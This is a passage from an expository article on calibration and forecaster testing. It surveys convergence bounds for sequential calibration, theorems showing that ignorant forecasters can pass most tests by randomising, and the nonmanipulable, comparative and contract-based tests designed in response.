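Foster and Hart show that a weaker kind of calibration is possible even then. Ordinary calibration treats 69.9% and 70% as different forecasts and sums their errors separately. Under what they call continuous calibration, each day counts towards several neighbouring bins, in shares that change gradually with the forecast, so the past error near a forecast $c$ varies continuously with $c$. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees either a forecast where this error is zero, or a forecast of 0% or 100% where the next outcome cannot increase it. The forecaster announces that number. She doesn't need to randomise, and the method works even if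 the rainmaker sees the forecast before he acts. The weather that made the coin-bias forecaster miscalibrated no longer does so, because her 50% days and her 49% days mostly share the same bins and their errors cancel.

### How many forecasts it takes

Researchers usually measure how quickly a forecaster becomes calibrated by the cumulative error, which is the ECE multiplied by the number of forecasts $T$. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, credit the first guarantee, a cumulative error of order $T^{2/3}$, to Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains the exponent. With $m$ grid points, rounding contributes an error of order $T/m$, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. The rest of the error is of order $\sqrt{mT}$, which grows as the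 grid gets finer because there are fewer days at each point. The two are equal when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, where each is about $T^{2/3}$.

Dagan and colleagues were the first to improve on this exponent in more than twenty years, though they did not specify by how much. They did it by analysing a simple board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other writes a plus or a minus in it. Before writing, the second player may erase any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to its right. The first player wants as many signs as possible left at the end, and the second wants few.

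Each cell stands for a narrow range of forecasts. A plus sign means it has rained more often than the forecaster said when using those forecasts, and a minus sign means it has rained less often. If the chance of rain today is higher than a forecast marked with a minus, repeating that forecast will on average reduce its error, so the rules let the second player erase minus signs on the left. A good strategy for the second player therefore translates into a good way of forecasting. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gives a better strategy for this player and proves a bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$, the first with an explicit exponent below 2/3.

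Their proof relies on Hart's minimax step, so it provides no practical method. Zhang had already turned the improvement by Dagan and colleagues into an explicit algorithm in July 2026, but its running time for $T$ forecasts grows like $T^{7/2}\log T$. Ignoring constants, 100,000 forecasts would take more than $10^{17}$ steps. The hedging algorithm only has to check the sums each day.

Dagan and colleagues also showed that no procedure can guarantee a cumulative error below the order of $T^{0.54389}$. Their proof uses outcomes from a random process that is fixed before the first forecast and does not depend on the forecasts, so the bound applies even to someone who knows the process. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

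When calibration pools nearby forecasts, the smallest expected error a forecaster can guarantee over $T$ forecasts grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. This error, called the smooth calibration error, is the largest value of $\sum_t f(p_t)(x_t-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the forecast, $x_t$ is the outcome, and $f$ can be any function that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. Because $f$ changes slowly, forecasts of 49% and 50% get almost the same weight. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proved that some outcomes force every forecaster to have an expected error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$. Earlier work had already found forecasters who achieve order $\sqrt T$.

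Fair coin tosses don't prove such a bound, because a forecaster can keep her smooth error far below $\sqrt T$ on them by adjusting her forecasts slightly to cancel past errors. Ji and Gu counter this with a rainmaker who raises the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than she forecast. She then has to move her forecasts further from 50% to bring the total difference between rain and forecasts back down, and this distortion adds to her smooth error through a function $f$ that slopes across the range. If she lets the total reach $\tfrac13\sqrt T$, the rainmaker repeats the same weather until the end, so the total can never shrink.

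Dividing each bound by $T$ gives a rough error per forecast, if the unknown constants are taken to be 1.

| | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guarantee, $T^{2/3}$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| October 2026 guarantee, $T^{0.6629}$ | 0.21 | 0.097 | 0.021 |
| Lower limit, $T^{0.54389}$ | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| Smooth calibration, $T^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

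These figures depend heavily on the constants. The first row is reliable because Hart's proof gives a constant of about 1. Dai and Fishelson's theorem does not specify the constant, so the small advantage in the second row could easily be a disadvantage for any realistic number of forecasts. For smooth calibration, Ji and Gu's lower bound is about a seventeenth of the figures in the last row. They also report that an explicit forecaster who never randomises can stay within a total distance of $2\sqrt T+1$ from a perfectly calibrated sequence after $T$ forecasts. That is at most 0.21 per forecast after 100 forecasts, 0.064 after 1,000 and 0.006 after 100,000.

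These guarantees are of little use to a person with 100 resolved questions. An ECE of 0.2 is poor, since a truthful expert forecasting fair coin flips averages about 0.04 over 100 flips. A forecaster who wants to look calibrated over 100 questions would do better to guess the base rate and repeat it, if the rate is reasonably steady. At 100,000 forecasts, the guarantee of about two percentage points would look respectable, but only an automated system or a large organisation is likely to make that many. The guarantees cover the worst possible outcomes, and hedging may do better on ordinary ones.

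### Adding more checks

Dawid's test checks calibration only on the days picked out by a rule, such as "days after a dry day." It is harder to pass than an ordinary calibration check, but a forecaster who knows the rules beforehand can prepare for all of them.

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated on any list of rules for choosing which days to check, even an infinite list, as long as the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whatever the outcomes, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of the event shrinks to zero on the days each rule selects, provided the rule selects infinitely many. The list could include every rule that a computer can carry out, although no computer could then carry out her method. If the tester instead draws a rule at random and she knows the probabilities of the draw, she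 still passes almost every rule he could pick.

Lehrer's method, which weighs the rules against one another, becomes very crude when the rules only pick out days on which to check for rain. The forecaster adds up the average errors so far of the rules that apply today, giving less weight to rules that have already applied on many days. If the total is positive, it has rained more than she forecast, and she says 100%. If it is negative, she says 0%. Today's error is then either zero or opposite in sign to the total. She can pass both "every day" and "days after a dry day" while forecasting almost only 0% and 100%.

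Looking separately at the days on which she said 100% would expose this immediately. Lehrer's rules can depend on past weather and past forecasts but not on today's forecast, so she can pass them without randomising. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra removed this restriction in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, which circulated in 1999 and appeared in 2003. Lehrer reports that their rules can also depend on today's forecast, and that the forecaster can still pass by choosing at random from a finite set of forecasts.

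Lehrer's theorem applies to the infinite long run and gives no rate of convergence, so a tester with a long list of rules and a short record may still catch the forecaster. She also needs to know the list, because a rule she hasn't prepared for can expose her. Oakes's argument implies that any method that doesn't randomise fails some rule on some sequence of outcomes. Lehrer conjectured that a forecaster can manipulate any set of these checks that truthful forecasters are certain to pass, and later theorems give a similar result for tests unrelated to calibration.

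## Why most tests of a single forecaster can be passed without knowledge

Calibration is only one of the things a tester could check. He might look at how probable the forecaster's numbers made the weather that followed, or invent a test that nobody has tried before. Between 2003 and 2008 a few economists proved that nearly all such tests have the same weakness as calibration. Their argument has three premises:

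1. The test rarely fails an informed forecaster who tells the truth, whatever process generates the outcomes.
2. The tester uses only the outcomes and the forecasts she made along the way.
3. The forecaster knows the test and may choose her forecasts partly at random.

An ignorant forecaster therefore has a strategy that, for every sequence of outcomes, passes the test with almost the same probability that the test guarantees to an informed forecaster.

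### A ten-day test

Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain on each of ten days. Afterwards, the tester multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% contributes a factor of 0.7 if it rained and 0.3 if it didn't. The product is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole ten-day sequence. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences, and the tester fails the forecaster if the product is below $0.05/1024$, or about 1 in 20,000.

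This test rarely fails an informed forecaster. If the true process is $P$ and she reports it, she fails only on sequences $s$ with $P(s)<0.05/1024$. There are at most 1,024 of them, so

$$\Pr(\text{fail})=\sum_{s:\,P(s)<0.05/1024}P(s)\;<\;1024\times\frac{0.05}{1024}=0.05 .$$

The calculation makes no assumption about the weather. The chance of rain can change daily or depend on everything that went before.

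Some forecasters fail this test. Someone who says 90% every day passes if four of the ten days are dry and fails if five are. Someone who says 100% and is wrong once fails immediately. But a forecaster who says 50% every day always gets a product of exactly $1/1024$, which is 20 times the threshold. She passes whatever the weather, so no expert can have a better record on this test.

For a harsher test, the tester could ask for her complete theory, which gives a probability for every possible sequence, and rank the 1,024 sequences from least to most probable. Starting with the least probable, he marks as many sequences as he can without their total probability exceeding 5%, and he fails her if the actual sequence is one of them. He breaks ties by ranking lowest the sequences that look least like coin tosses, such as ten wet days. The false rejection rate is still at most 5%, but saying 50%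 every day is no longer safe, because all the sequences then tie and she fails on 51 of them.

She can get round this by randomising. She divides the sequences into 20 groups of 51, with four left over, picks one group at random, and announces a theory in which each sequence in that group is 1% less probable than each sequence outside it. The tester will fail her only if the actual weather falls in that group, and the chance of this is at most 1 in 20. She therefore passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence, although all her daily forecasts lie between 49.7% and 50.3%.

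### The minimax argument

The same thing works for any test with a deadline of $n$ days. Write $T(P,s)=1$ if a forecaster who announces the theory $P$ passes when the sequence $s$ occurs, and $T(P,s)=0$ if she fails. The first premise is that for every $P$,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,T(P,s)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

Now imagine a game in which nature picks the sequence, the forecaster picks the theory, and she wins if she passes. If nature picks at random, its strategy is a probability distribution $Q$ over sequences. A theory is also a probability distribution over sequences, so a forecaster who knew $Q$ could simply announce it. By the first premise she would win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

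$$\min_Q\max_P\sum_s Q(s)\,T(P,s)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Hart used for calibration, allows the two sides to move in the opposite order. There is a random choice of theory, $\zeta$, with

$$\min_s\ \sum_P \zeta(P)\,T(P,s)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

The theorem requires both sides to have finitely many options. Nature chooses among $2^n$ sequences. The forecaster has infinitely many theories, but she needs at most $2^{2^n}$ of them, because theories that pass on exactly the same sequences are interchangeable. She draws one from $\zeta$ before the first day and reads her daily forecasts from it.

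This proof does not use the second premise, because $T$ can depend on the whole theory, including its predictions for weather that never occurred. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that an ignorant forecaster can choose any number of days in advance and survive any test that satisfies the first premise for that long, though a longer record can still expose her.

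### Tests without a deadline

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) contains the first general theorem. It defines a test as any function that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail, and it uses a more general minimax theorem, published by Ky Fan in 1953. According to Olszewski and Sandroni, the result covers tests that accept a truthful expert within a fixed number of observations and use only the forecasts made along the way.

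If the tester can wait as long as he likes, both sides have infinitely many options, and the order of moves may matter again. For example, in a game where two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, a player who knows the other's number can always win, but a player who doesn't has no method, even a random one, that wins reliably against every number the opponent might name.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, overcame this difficulty for tests in which the decision to fail a forecaster on a given day depends only on the outcomes and predictions up to that day. Such a test ignores, to use their example, the prediction "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". A tester who used this prediction could reject a theory today, before observing either day.

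They restrict the forecaster to a finite list of percentages each day, with a finer list on each later day. Rounding the true probabilities to these lists changes the probability of any event by less than some small $\delta$, so a forecaster who reports the rounded probabilities still passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$. For $\delta=1\%$, the lists have to be fine enough that the rounding errors over infinitely many days add up to about an eighth of a percentage point. Each failure then depends on finitely many choices from finite lists, so Fan's theorem applies. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence, however long the tester waits.

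This theorem also covers many tests that have little to do with calibration. For example, a tester could invent a rival whose forecast is ten points higher than the forecaster's whenever she says 50% or less, and ten points lower whenever she says more. The forecaster passes if, in the long run, her forecasts give the actual sequence of weather a far higher probability than the rival's do. If she says 50% every day and it always rains, she fails, because the rival says 60%. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can randomise her forecasts so that she almost certainly passes, whatever the weather turns out to be.

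The theorem can fail when a tester uses predictions about unrealised futures and has unlimited data. An ignorant forecaster still has one strategy that passes the test for 100 days, another that passes for 1,000, and so on. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that some of these strategies converge to a limiting strategy, but that the limiting strategy doesn't pass on every sequence of outcomes.

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) drops the requirement that a failing forecaster must fail on some definite day. The tester may use the whole infinite record, for example to check whether the calibration error shrinks to zero. The theorem covers every Borel test, which roughly means every test that can be built from statements about finitely many days by using "and", "or" and "not" countably many times. Practically any test a person would write down is Borel. The proof relies on Donald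 Martin's 1998 theorem about infinite games in which both players move at once, and it gives no method for finding the forecaster's strategy.

Shmaya's tester knows only the forecasts that the forecaster actually gave. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* also lets the tester look at what the forecaster's theory would have predicted, up to the current day, if the weather had been different. Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Shmaya also shows that asking for forecasts several days ahead doesn't help the tester, even if the number of days varies. To use the forecaster's predictions about the future, a tester has to ask about events that no finite number of days can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often.

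There is one exception, which relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. The axiom implies that there is an uncountable set $M$ of infinite weather sequences to which any process assigns probability zero if it gives no single sequence a positive probability. Shmaya's tester fails the forecaster if the actual sequence is in $M$ and her forecasts gave that sequence probability zero.

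An informed forecaster passes this test with probability one, because the actual sequence almost surely either lies outside $M$ or is one to which she gave positive probability. An ignorant forecaster who randomises over theories can give positive probability to only countably many sequences, so the uncountable set $M$ contains sequences on which she is certain to fail. Nobody could run this test, because it requires an infinite record and a set that is not Borel. Shmaya notes that in some versions of set theory without the axiom of choice, his theorem holds for every test.

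### Protecting every informed forecaster

The first premise is the most demanding. It requires the tester to protect an expert on coin tosses, an expert on a perfectly regular climate and an expert on any process in between. Pomatto objects that economists and statisticians are rarely so agnostic, and usually assume a specific model with only a few unknown parameters.

Olszewski and Sandroni defend the premise on two grounds. It is very hard to show that inflation or GDP follows any of the standard kinds of process, so a tester who rules out the others may reject a correct theory without testing it. And if the tester knew that the process was just repeated tosses of one biased coin, he could estimate the bias from the data and wouldn't need an expert. They add that it can be worth learning that something is unpredictable. Economists, for example, have put a lot of work into testing whether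 asset prices follow a random walk.

The defence is more convincing for the economy than for the weather, because a century of weather data rules out many processes. But which processes the tester can rule out also matters. For instance, the theorem still holds if everyone knows that the chance of rain always lies between 20% and 40%. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, with a fixed deadline, it also holds for exchangeable processes, in which the probability of a sequence of wet and dry days doesn't depend on their order.

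A test can require knowledge if the permitted theories exclude the safe answers. Suppose the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day, and a forecaster must say which. She passes if she says 90% and most of the next ten days are wet, or if she says 10% and most are dry. An informed forecaster fails about 0.2% of the time, while an ignorant one can't guarantee herself much more than a 50% chance of passing. The safe answer would be that both possibilities are equally likely, but the test doesn't permit that theory.

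An example of Pomatto's shows that giving up the first premise isn't enough by itself. Suppose the tester passes a forecaster only if her theory gave the actual ten-day sequence a probability higher than $1/1024$, the probability it would have under fair coin tosses. This breaks the first premise, since an expert who correctly gives every sequence the fair-coin probability always fails. But an ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it probability zero and give each of the others $1/1023$. She passes unless the weather follows the sequence she picked, so her chance of passing is at least 99.9%.

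### Knowing the test and randomising

Forecasters often know the test, since a tournament has to publish its rules. A forecaster who doesn't know the test can still pass by guessing it correctly. She can even pass a test drawn at random if she knows the probabilities of the draw, as with Lehrer's checking rules.

A secret test is harder to manipulate. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two days of weather, which have four possible sequences, and one test for each sequence. The forecaster fails a test only if its sequence occurs and she gave that sequence a probability below 5/8. If she knows which test the tester will use, she can give its sequence 5/8 and always pass. When the test is secret, she can't guarantee a pass, because she can give 5/8 to only one sequence. However she randomises, there is a test and a sequence for which she passes with probability at most 1/4.

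These are poor tests, since they guarantee an informed forecaster only a 3/8 chance of passing, but the same problem arises with longer records. No single strategy guarantees a positive chance of passing whichever test is used, among those that satisfy the first two premises and have a false rejection rate of at most 50%. Keeping the test secret creates another problem, because a tester who reveals it only after seeing the outcomes could have chosen it to get the verdict he wanted.

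Few real forecasters draw their percentages at random, but some tests can be passed without doing so, as the ten-day example shows. Finding the right strategy is a bigger obstacle, because the minimax proof shows only that one exists. For a ten-day test, the forecaster may have to search through as many as $2^{1024}$ patterns of passes and fails, a number with 309 digits. Calibration tests are unusual because a simple recipe passes them. An ignorant forecaster may have no practical way to find a strategy that passes a complicated test.

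### What a pass can still show

The theorem shows that an ignorant forecaster could use a strategy to pass, but to judge what a pass means, a tester also needs to know how many ignorant forecasters use one. In the earlier example, 95% of skilled forecasters and 19% of unskilled ones pass, so a pass multiplies the odds of skill by five. If a tenth of the unskilled forecasters learn a strategy that passes 95% of the time, the unskilled pass rate rises to about 27%, and a pass multiplies the odds by about 3.6. If they all learn it, a pass is no evidence of skill. Records from before anyone had a reason to manipulate the test are therefore better evidence than later ones.

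Raising the penalty in the screening contract described earlier doesn't help separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. If failing a test with a 5% false rejection rate costs 100, any reward above 5 attracts an informed forecaster and, by the theorem, an ignorant one too. With a penalty of 1,000, the same is true of any reward above 50. Olszewski and Sandroni prove this for an ignorant forecaster who judges every strategy by its worst case. A less pessimistic one would be even more willing to accept the contract.

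Forecasts can also pass a test without being good. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni note that strategic forecasts can stay far from the true probabilities and may lack properties that the test doesn't check. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that papers on testing usually don't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether the expert is informed. A builder deciding whether to cover his concrete gets little help from a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, even if she has passed a test.

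A tester who keeps the whole record can learn more than whether a forecaster passed. In the climate where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, an informed forecaster gives the actual ten-day sequence a probability of 1, while someone who says 50% every day gives it $1/1024$. Both pass the ten-day test, but the tester can see by comparing their records which one could tell wet days from dry ones.

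## Tests that ignorance cannot reliably pass, and what they cost

An ignorant forecaster can pass almost any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, if every informed forecaster is likely to pass it too. To stop her, a tester has to demand more than daily forecasts, accept that some informed forecasters will fail, or add something such as a rival forecaster or a financial penalty. Economists have tried all three approaches. They call a test nonmanipulable if, however the forecaster randomises, there is some sequence of weather on which she will probably fail. This standard is modest because that sequence may be very unlikely to occur.

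### Asking for the whole theory

Suppose the forecaster must hand over a complete theory before the first day. The tester finds the smallest number of days $t$ for which her theory gives at most a 5% chance that the first $t$ days are all dry and it rains later. Such a $t$ always exists because this chance shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. He fails her if the first $t$ days are in fact dry and it rains later. An informed forecaster therefore fails at most 5% of the time.

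For a theory of 50% every day, $t$ is 5, because five dry days in a row have a probability of 1/32. A forecaster could delay failure by announcing that it will stay dry for 1,000 days and rain on the next. Her $t$ is then 1,001, so she can't fail for almost three years. She could also pick a theory at random from a long list, each with its own $t$. But there is some number of days, $n$, such that $t$ is at most $n$ for 99% of her possible draws. If a drought lasts $n$ days and then ends, she fails with a probability of at least 99%.

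The test that Olszewski and Sandroni construct in *A nonmanipulable test* applies this idea to many sequences besides the endless drought. The tester lists, for example, every sequence that is dry from some day onwards, so that any record so far matches the start of a sequence on the list. For the $i$-th sequence he finds the number of days $t_i$ for which her theory gives a probability of at most $1/2^{k+i}$ to weather that matches the sequence for $t_i$ days and departs from it later. He fails her if this happens for any sequence on the list. Her theory gives all these events together a probability of at most

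$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^{k+i}}=\frac{1}{2^k},$$

so with $k=5$ the false rejection rate is at most about 3%. The full version fails her only if she would fail for every $k$, which brings the false rejection rate down to zero.

Daily forecasts don't give the tester enough information to work out $t$, because he needs to know what she would forecast deep into a drought, even if it rains in the first week. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg published a nonmanipulable test of whole theories in 2006, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni add that nobody could determine whether even a simple theory, such as 50% every day, had failed that test on a simple, regular sequence.

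A whole theory is hard to supply. Thirty days of weather require more than a billion forecasts, one for each possible record, so only a formula or a computer model could produce them. The test also has no deadline, and an ignorant forecaster can delay failure as long as she likes, as the 1,000-day drought shows.

The weather that would make her fail may also be extremely improbable. If each day's weather is like a fair coin toss, a drought of 1,001 days has a probability of about 1 in $10^{301}$. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this problem affects every test that all informed forecasters are likely to pass. For any process the forecaster picks, she can randomise so that the sequences on which she is likely to pass have a total probability as close to 1 as she wants under that process. They don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely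 to fail their own test, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

### Failing some informed forecasters

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, goes back to daily forecasts but gives the tester beliefs of his own. Suppose the tester thinks the chance of rain is the same every day but has no idea what it is. He then makes the same forecasts as Dawid's coin-bias forecaster. The test divides the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual weather by the probability that he gave to it. She passes if two things are true:

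1. In the long run, this ratio stays above 1.
2. The squared differences between her forecasts and his add up to infinity.

The second condition stops her from making bold guesses until she is ahead and then copying him forever. She has to keep disagreeing with him, which hurts her chances of passing if she knows no more than he does. Suppose her forecasts always differ from his by ten percentage points. According to his beliefs, the expected square root of the ratio then falls by at least 0.5% a day. After 1,000 days it is below 0.007, so the chance that the ratio is above 1 is less than 1%. Over an infinite record, his beliefs imply that she is certain to fail.

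An informed forecaster who knows that the chance is 70% passes. The tester's forecasts approach 70%, but the squared gap after $n$ days still averages about $0.21/n$, and the sum of $1/n$ over all days is infinite. She would fail if the tester's forecasts approached the true chances much faster. Stewart argues that failing her would then do little harm, because the tester can forecast almost as well without her.

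Stewart proves that, whatever the tester believes, the processes on which informed forecasters can fail form a meagre set. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set of weather sequences is nowhere dense if, whatever the weather has been so far, some further stretch of weather would leave no sequence in the set possible. The definition for sets of processes is similar. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, obtain the same kind of guarantee as Stewart with a test based on calibration.

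But a meagre set can have a probability of one. The sequences in which the share of wet days settles at 50% form a meagre set, because a long enough drought can always move the share away from 50%. If fair coin tosses decide which days are wet, the sequence will fall in that set with probability one. Sandroni and Shmaya acknowledge that topological size does not indicate how likely a test is to expose an ignorant forecaster. They also point out that most classes of processes used in modelling are meagre. A test could therefore fail every informed forecaster in a whole branch of applied statistics and still satisfy the topological guarantee.

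Stewart's other guarantee is more useful. Under the tester's beliefs, an informed forecaster is no more likely to fail than the tester is to learn the true probabilities that quickly. In the coin-bias example, the chance of failure is zero. Like the guarantee against ignorant forecasters, this one is only as reliable as the tester's beliefs.

### Ruling out some processes

A tester who knows something about the process can reject theories that contradict what he knows. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* gives an example in which he rules out theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. The forecaster passes if her theory is permitted and gave the actual weather a probability at least, for example, 20 times as high as fair coin tosses would. If the weather were generated by fair coin tosses, the ratio of these two probabilities would have an expected value of at most 1 for any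 theory, so it would reach 20 at most 5% of the time. So however she randomises her choice of theory, there is at least one weather sequence on which her probability of passing is at most 5%.

If the true chance each day is either 70% or 30%, an informed forecaster who reports it passes about 95% of the time after 120 days. Requiring forecasters to beat the coin-toss benchmark by a factor of 20 is essential, because Pomatto's trick of giving one randomly chosen ten-day sequence a probability of zero beats it almost every time, but only by 0.1%. The drawback is that someone who correctly reports that the weather is unpredictable automatically fails.

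A class of processes is testable if some test with a finite record rarely fails informed forecasters and gives ignorant ones almost no guarantee of passing. Pomatto found that a class is testable if and only if a Bayesian who knows only that the true process belongs to it could hold prior beliefs that make her forecasts differ almost completely from those of every process in the class. This means that for each process, some event is nearly certain under her forecasts but nearly impossible under that process.

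In one simple class of processes, the chance of rain is the same every day. A Bayesian who starts with all chances equally likely keeps changing her forecast as the days go by, which no process in the class does. In Pomatto's test, the forecaster names one percentage and passes if the actual weather was more probable under that percentage than under the Bayesian's forecasts. After 100 days, the forecaster passes if the observed number of wet days had a probability above 1/101 under the named percentage. A forecaster who said 70% passes if between 61 and 79 days were wet, and fails only about 4% of the time if 70% is correct.

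Over 100 days, an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee more than about a 21% chance of passing. If all chances of rain are equally likely, so are all 101 possible numbers of wet days, and any percentage she forecasts passes for at most 21 of them. Over 10,000 days, the most she can guarantee is about a 3% chance.

The test works because the forecaster isn't allowed to copy the Bayesian. If the tester permits all exchangeable processes, the forecaster can copy him, and tests with a deadline become manipulable again. An exchangeable process is equivalent to drawing a coin's bias at random and then tossing that coin for ever. Sandroni and Shmaya found a test for this class that uses an infinite record. The tester learns the bias from the record, and learns from the daily forecasts which distribution the forecaster thinks the bias came from. The tester can then apply a version of the whole-theory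 test to that distribution and the one number drawn from it. A finite record is not enough, even if it gives an extremely accurate estimate of the bias.

In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) allow processes that a forecaster can learn about from data, as she can with most standard statistical models. The expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. For example, she might promise to state by 1 June the share of wet days over the following year to within two percentage points. An informed expert can choose a date that lets her keep the promise, but an ignorant one has no strategy for reliably keeping it.

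All these tests automatically reject an informed forecaster if the true process lies outside the permitted class. A larger class reduces this risk, but Pomatto shows that if a class contains every process sufficiently different from one fixed process, no testable class is larger.

### Making manipulation too hard to compute

The manipulation theorems assume that the forecaster can compute her strategy, however long that takes. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test for which finding such a strategy would be very difficult. They treat the sequence of wet and dry days as binary digits that encode a whole number followed by a list of possible prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and, once the number was known, she gave them a probability below some small $\varepsilon$.

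An informed forecaster rarely fails. Each number has only one correct factorisation, so if she gave it a probability below $\varepsilon$, it appears with a probability below $\varepsilon$. If an ignorant forecaster could pass on every sequence, she would have to give the right factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ after seeing the number. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing guesses from her forecasts and multiplying out each guess to check it. With $\varepsilon=5\%$ this would take about 20 guesses on average. Fortnow and Vohra consider a fast method of factoring unlikely to exist, and much commercial encryption depends on there not being one.

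The tester's job is easy because checking factors takes far less work than finding them. Fortnow and Vohra also give a harder version, which an ignorant forecaster could pass only by being able to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Real rainfall records don't encode the factors of large numbers, however, and everybody passes the test on any sequence that doesn't. The result shows that some tests are too hard to manipulate on every possible sequence. It doesn't protect calibration tests, which a forecaster can manipulate with calculations done by hand.

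### Comparing forecasters

If two forecasters answer the same questions and one of them is informed, the tester only has to identify the informed one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred and choose the forecaster with the larger product. The table applies this test to ten invented questions.

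| Question | Outcome | A's chance of yes | B's chance of yes | A's probability for the outcome ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| 2 | no | 30% | 40% | 1.17 |
| 3 | yes | 70% | 50% | 1.40 |
| 4 | no | 10% | 30% | 1.29 |
| 5 | no | 60% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 6 | yes | 90% | 70% | 1.29 |
| 7 | no | 20% | 40% | 1.33 |
| 8 | yes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 9 | yes | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
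| 10 | no | 20% | 30% | 1.14 |

The product of the last column is 3.5. If the tester initially thought A and B were equally likely to be the informed one, the odds are now 3.5 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 78%. But ten questions are not many. If question 4 had resolved yes, the product would have been 0.91 and B would have come out ahead. Even if A's percentages are exactly right and the questions are independent, A comes out ahead only about 74% of the time.

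The comparison becomes reliable with more questions. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result implies an uninformed forecaster has little chance of winning if she is far from the truth on more than a fixed number of questions, and that this number is the same whatever her strategy.

Comparison with an informed rival can expose an ignorant forecaster who would pass a test alone. Suppose nature tosses a coin to decide whether the chance of rain will be 90% every day or 10% every day. A lone forecaster who doesn't know the result can treat the coin toss as part of the process and make forecasts that are correct for the combined process. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this no longer works when her rival knows the result, because the rival will forecast 90% or 10% from the first day and build up a lead.

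Feinberg and Stewart's own test, cross-calibration, checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On the days when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, the frequency of the event can't match both forecasts, so if there are enough such days, at least one forecaster fails. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the others do. When an informed forecaster is present, an uninformed one fails with probability one, except on a meagre set of processes.

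Cross-calibration needs far more data than a likelihood comparison. If forecasts are grouped into ten ranges, the test has to check 100 combinations of forecasts for two forecasters and 100,000 for five.

Comparing forecasters is much weaker evidence of skill if none of them is informed. The likelihood test still favours one forecaster when both are guessing. More generally, Olszewski and Sandroni proved in *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) that if a test rarely rejects the true probabilities, several ignorant forecasters can each randomise independently and all be likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

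Feinberg and Stewart avoid this result with a stricter version of their test. The stricter version fails some informed forecasters, for example when the true chances rise gradually towards the boundary between two ranges. Under it, two ignorant forecasters who randomise independently can't both pass, except on a meagre set of sequences. If they coordinate their random draws, they can act as one forecaster and both pass.

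### A contract for people who can learn

Earlier contracts with a payment and a penalty failed because an ignorant forecaster could pass the test and so had no reason to refuse the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who can learn more before she reports, though she may know no more than anyone else at first. They cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time, although their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

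In their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome she considers least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. They give an example with two outcomes and two models, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. Suppose the outcomes are a wet month and a dry one, and a pilot study identifies the right model 75% of the time. Suppose also that the payment is $45, the penalty is $100, and the study costs $5.

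A charlatan who thinks the two models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so she expects to lose $5 and declines. An expert with the same belief can run the study and name the outcome that the study makes less likely. Her chance of paying the penalty is then 37.5%, and she expects to gain $45 − $37.50 − $5 = $2.50. An expert who already leans strongly towards one outcome can make money without the study, so every expert accepts.

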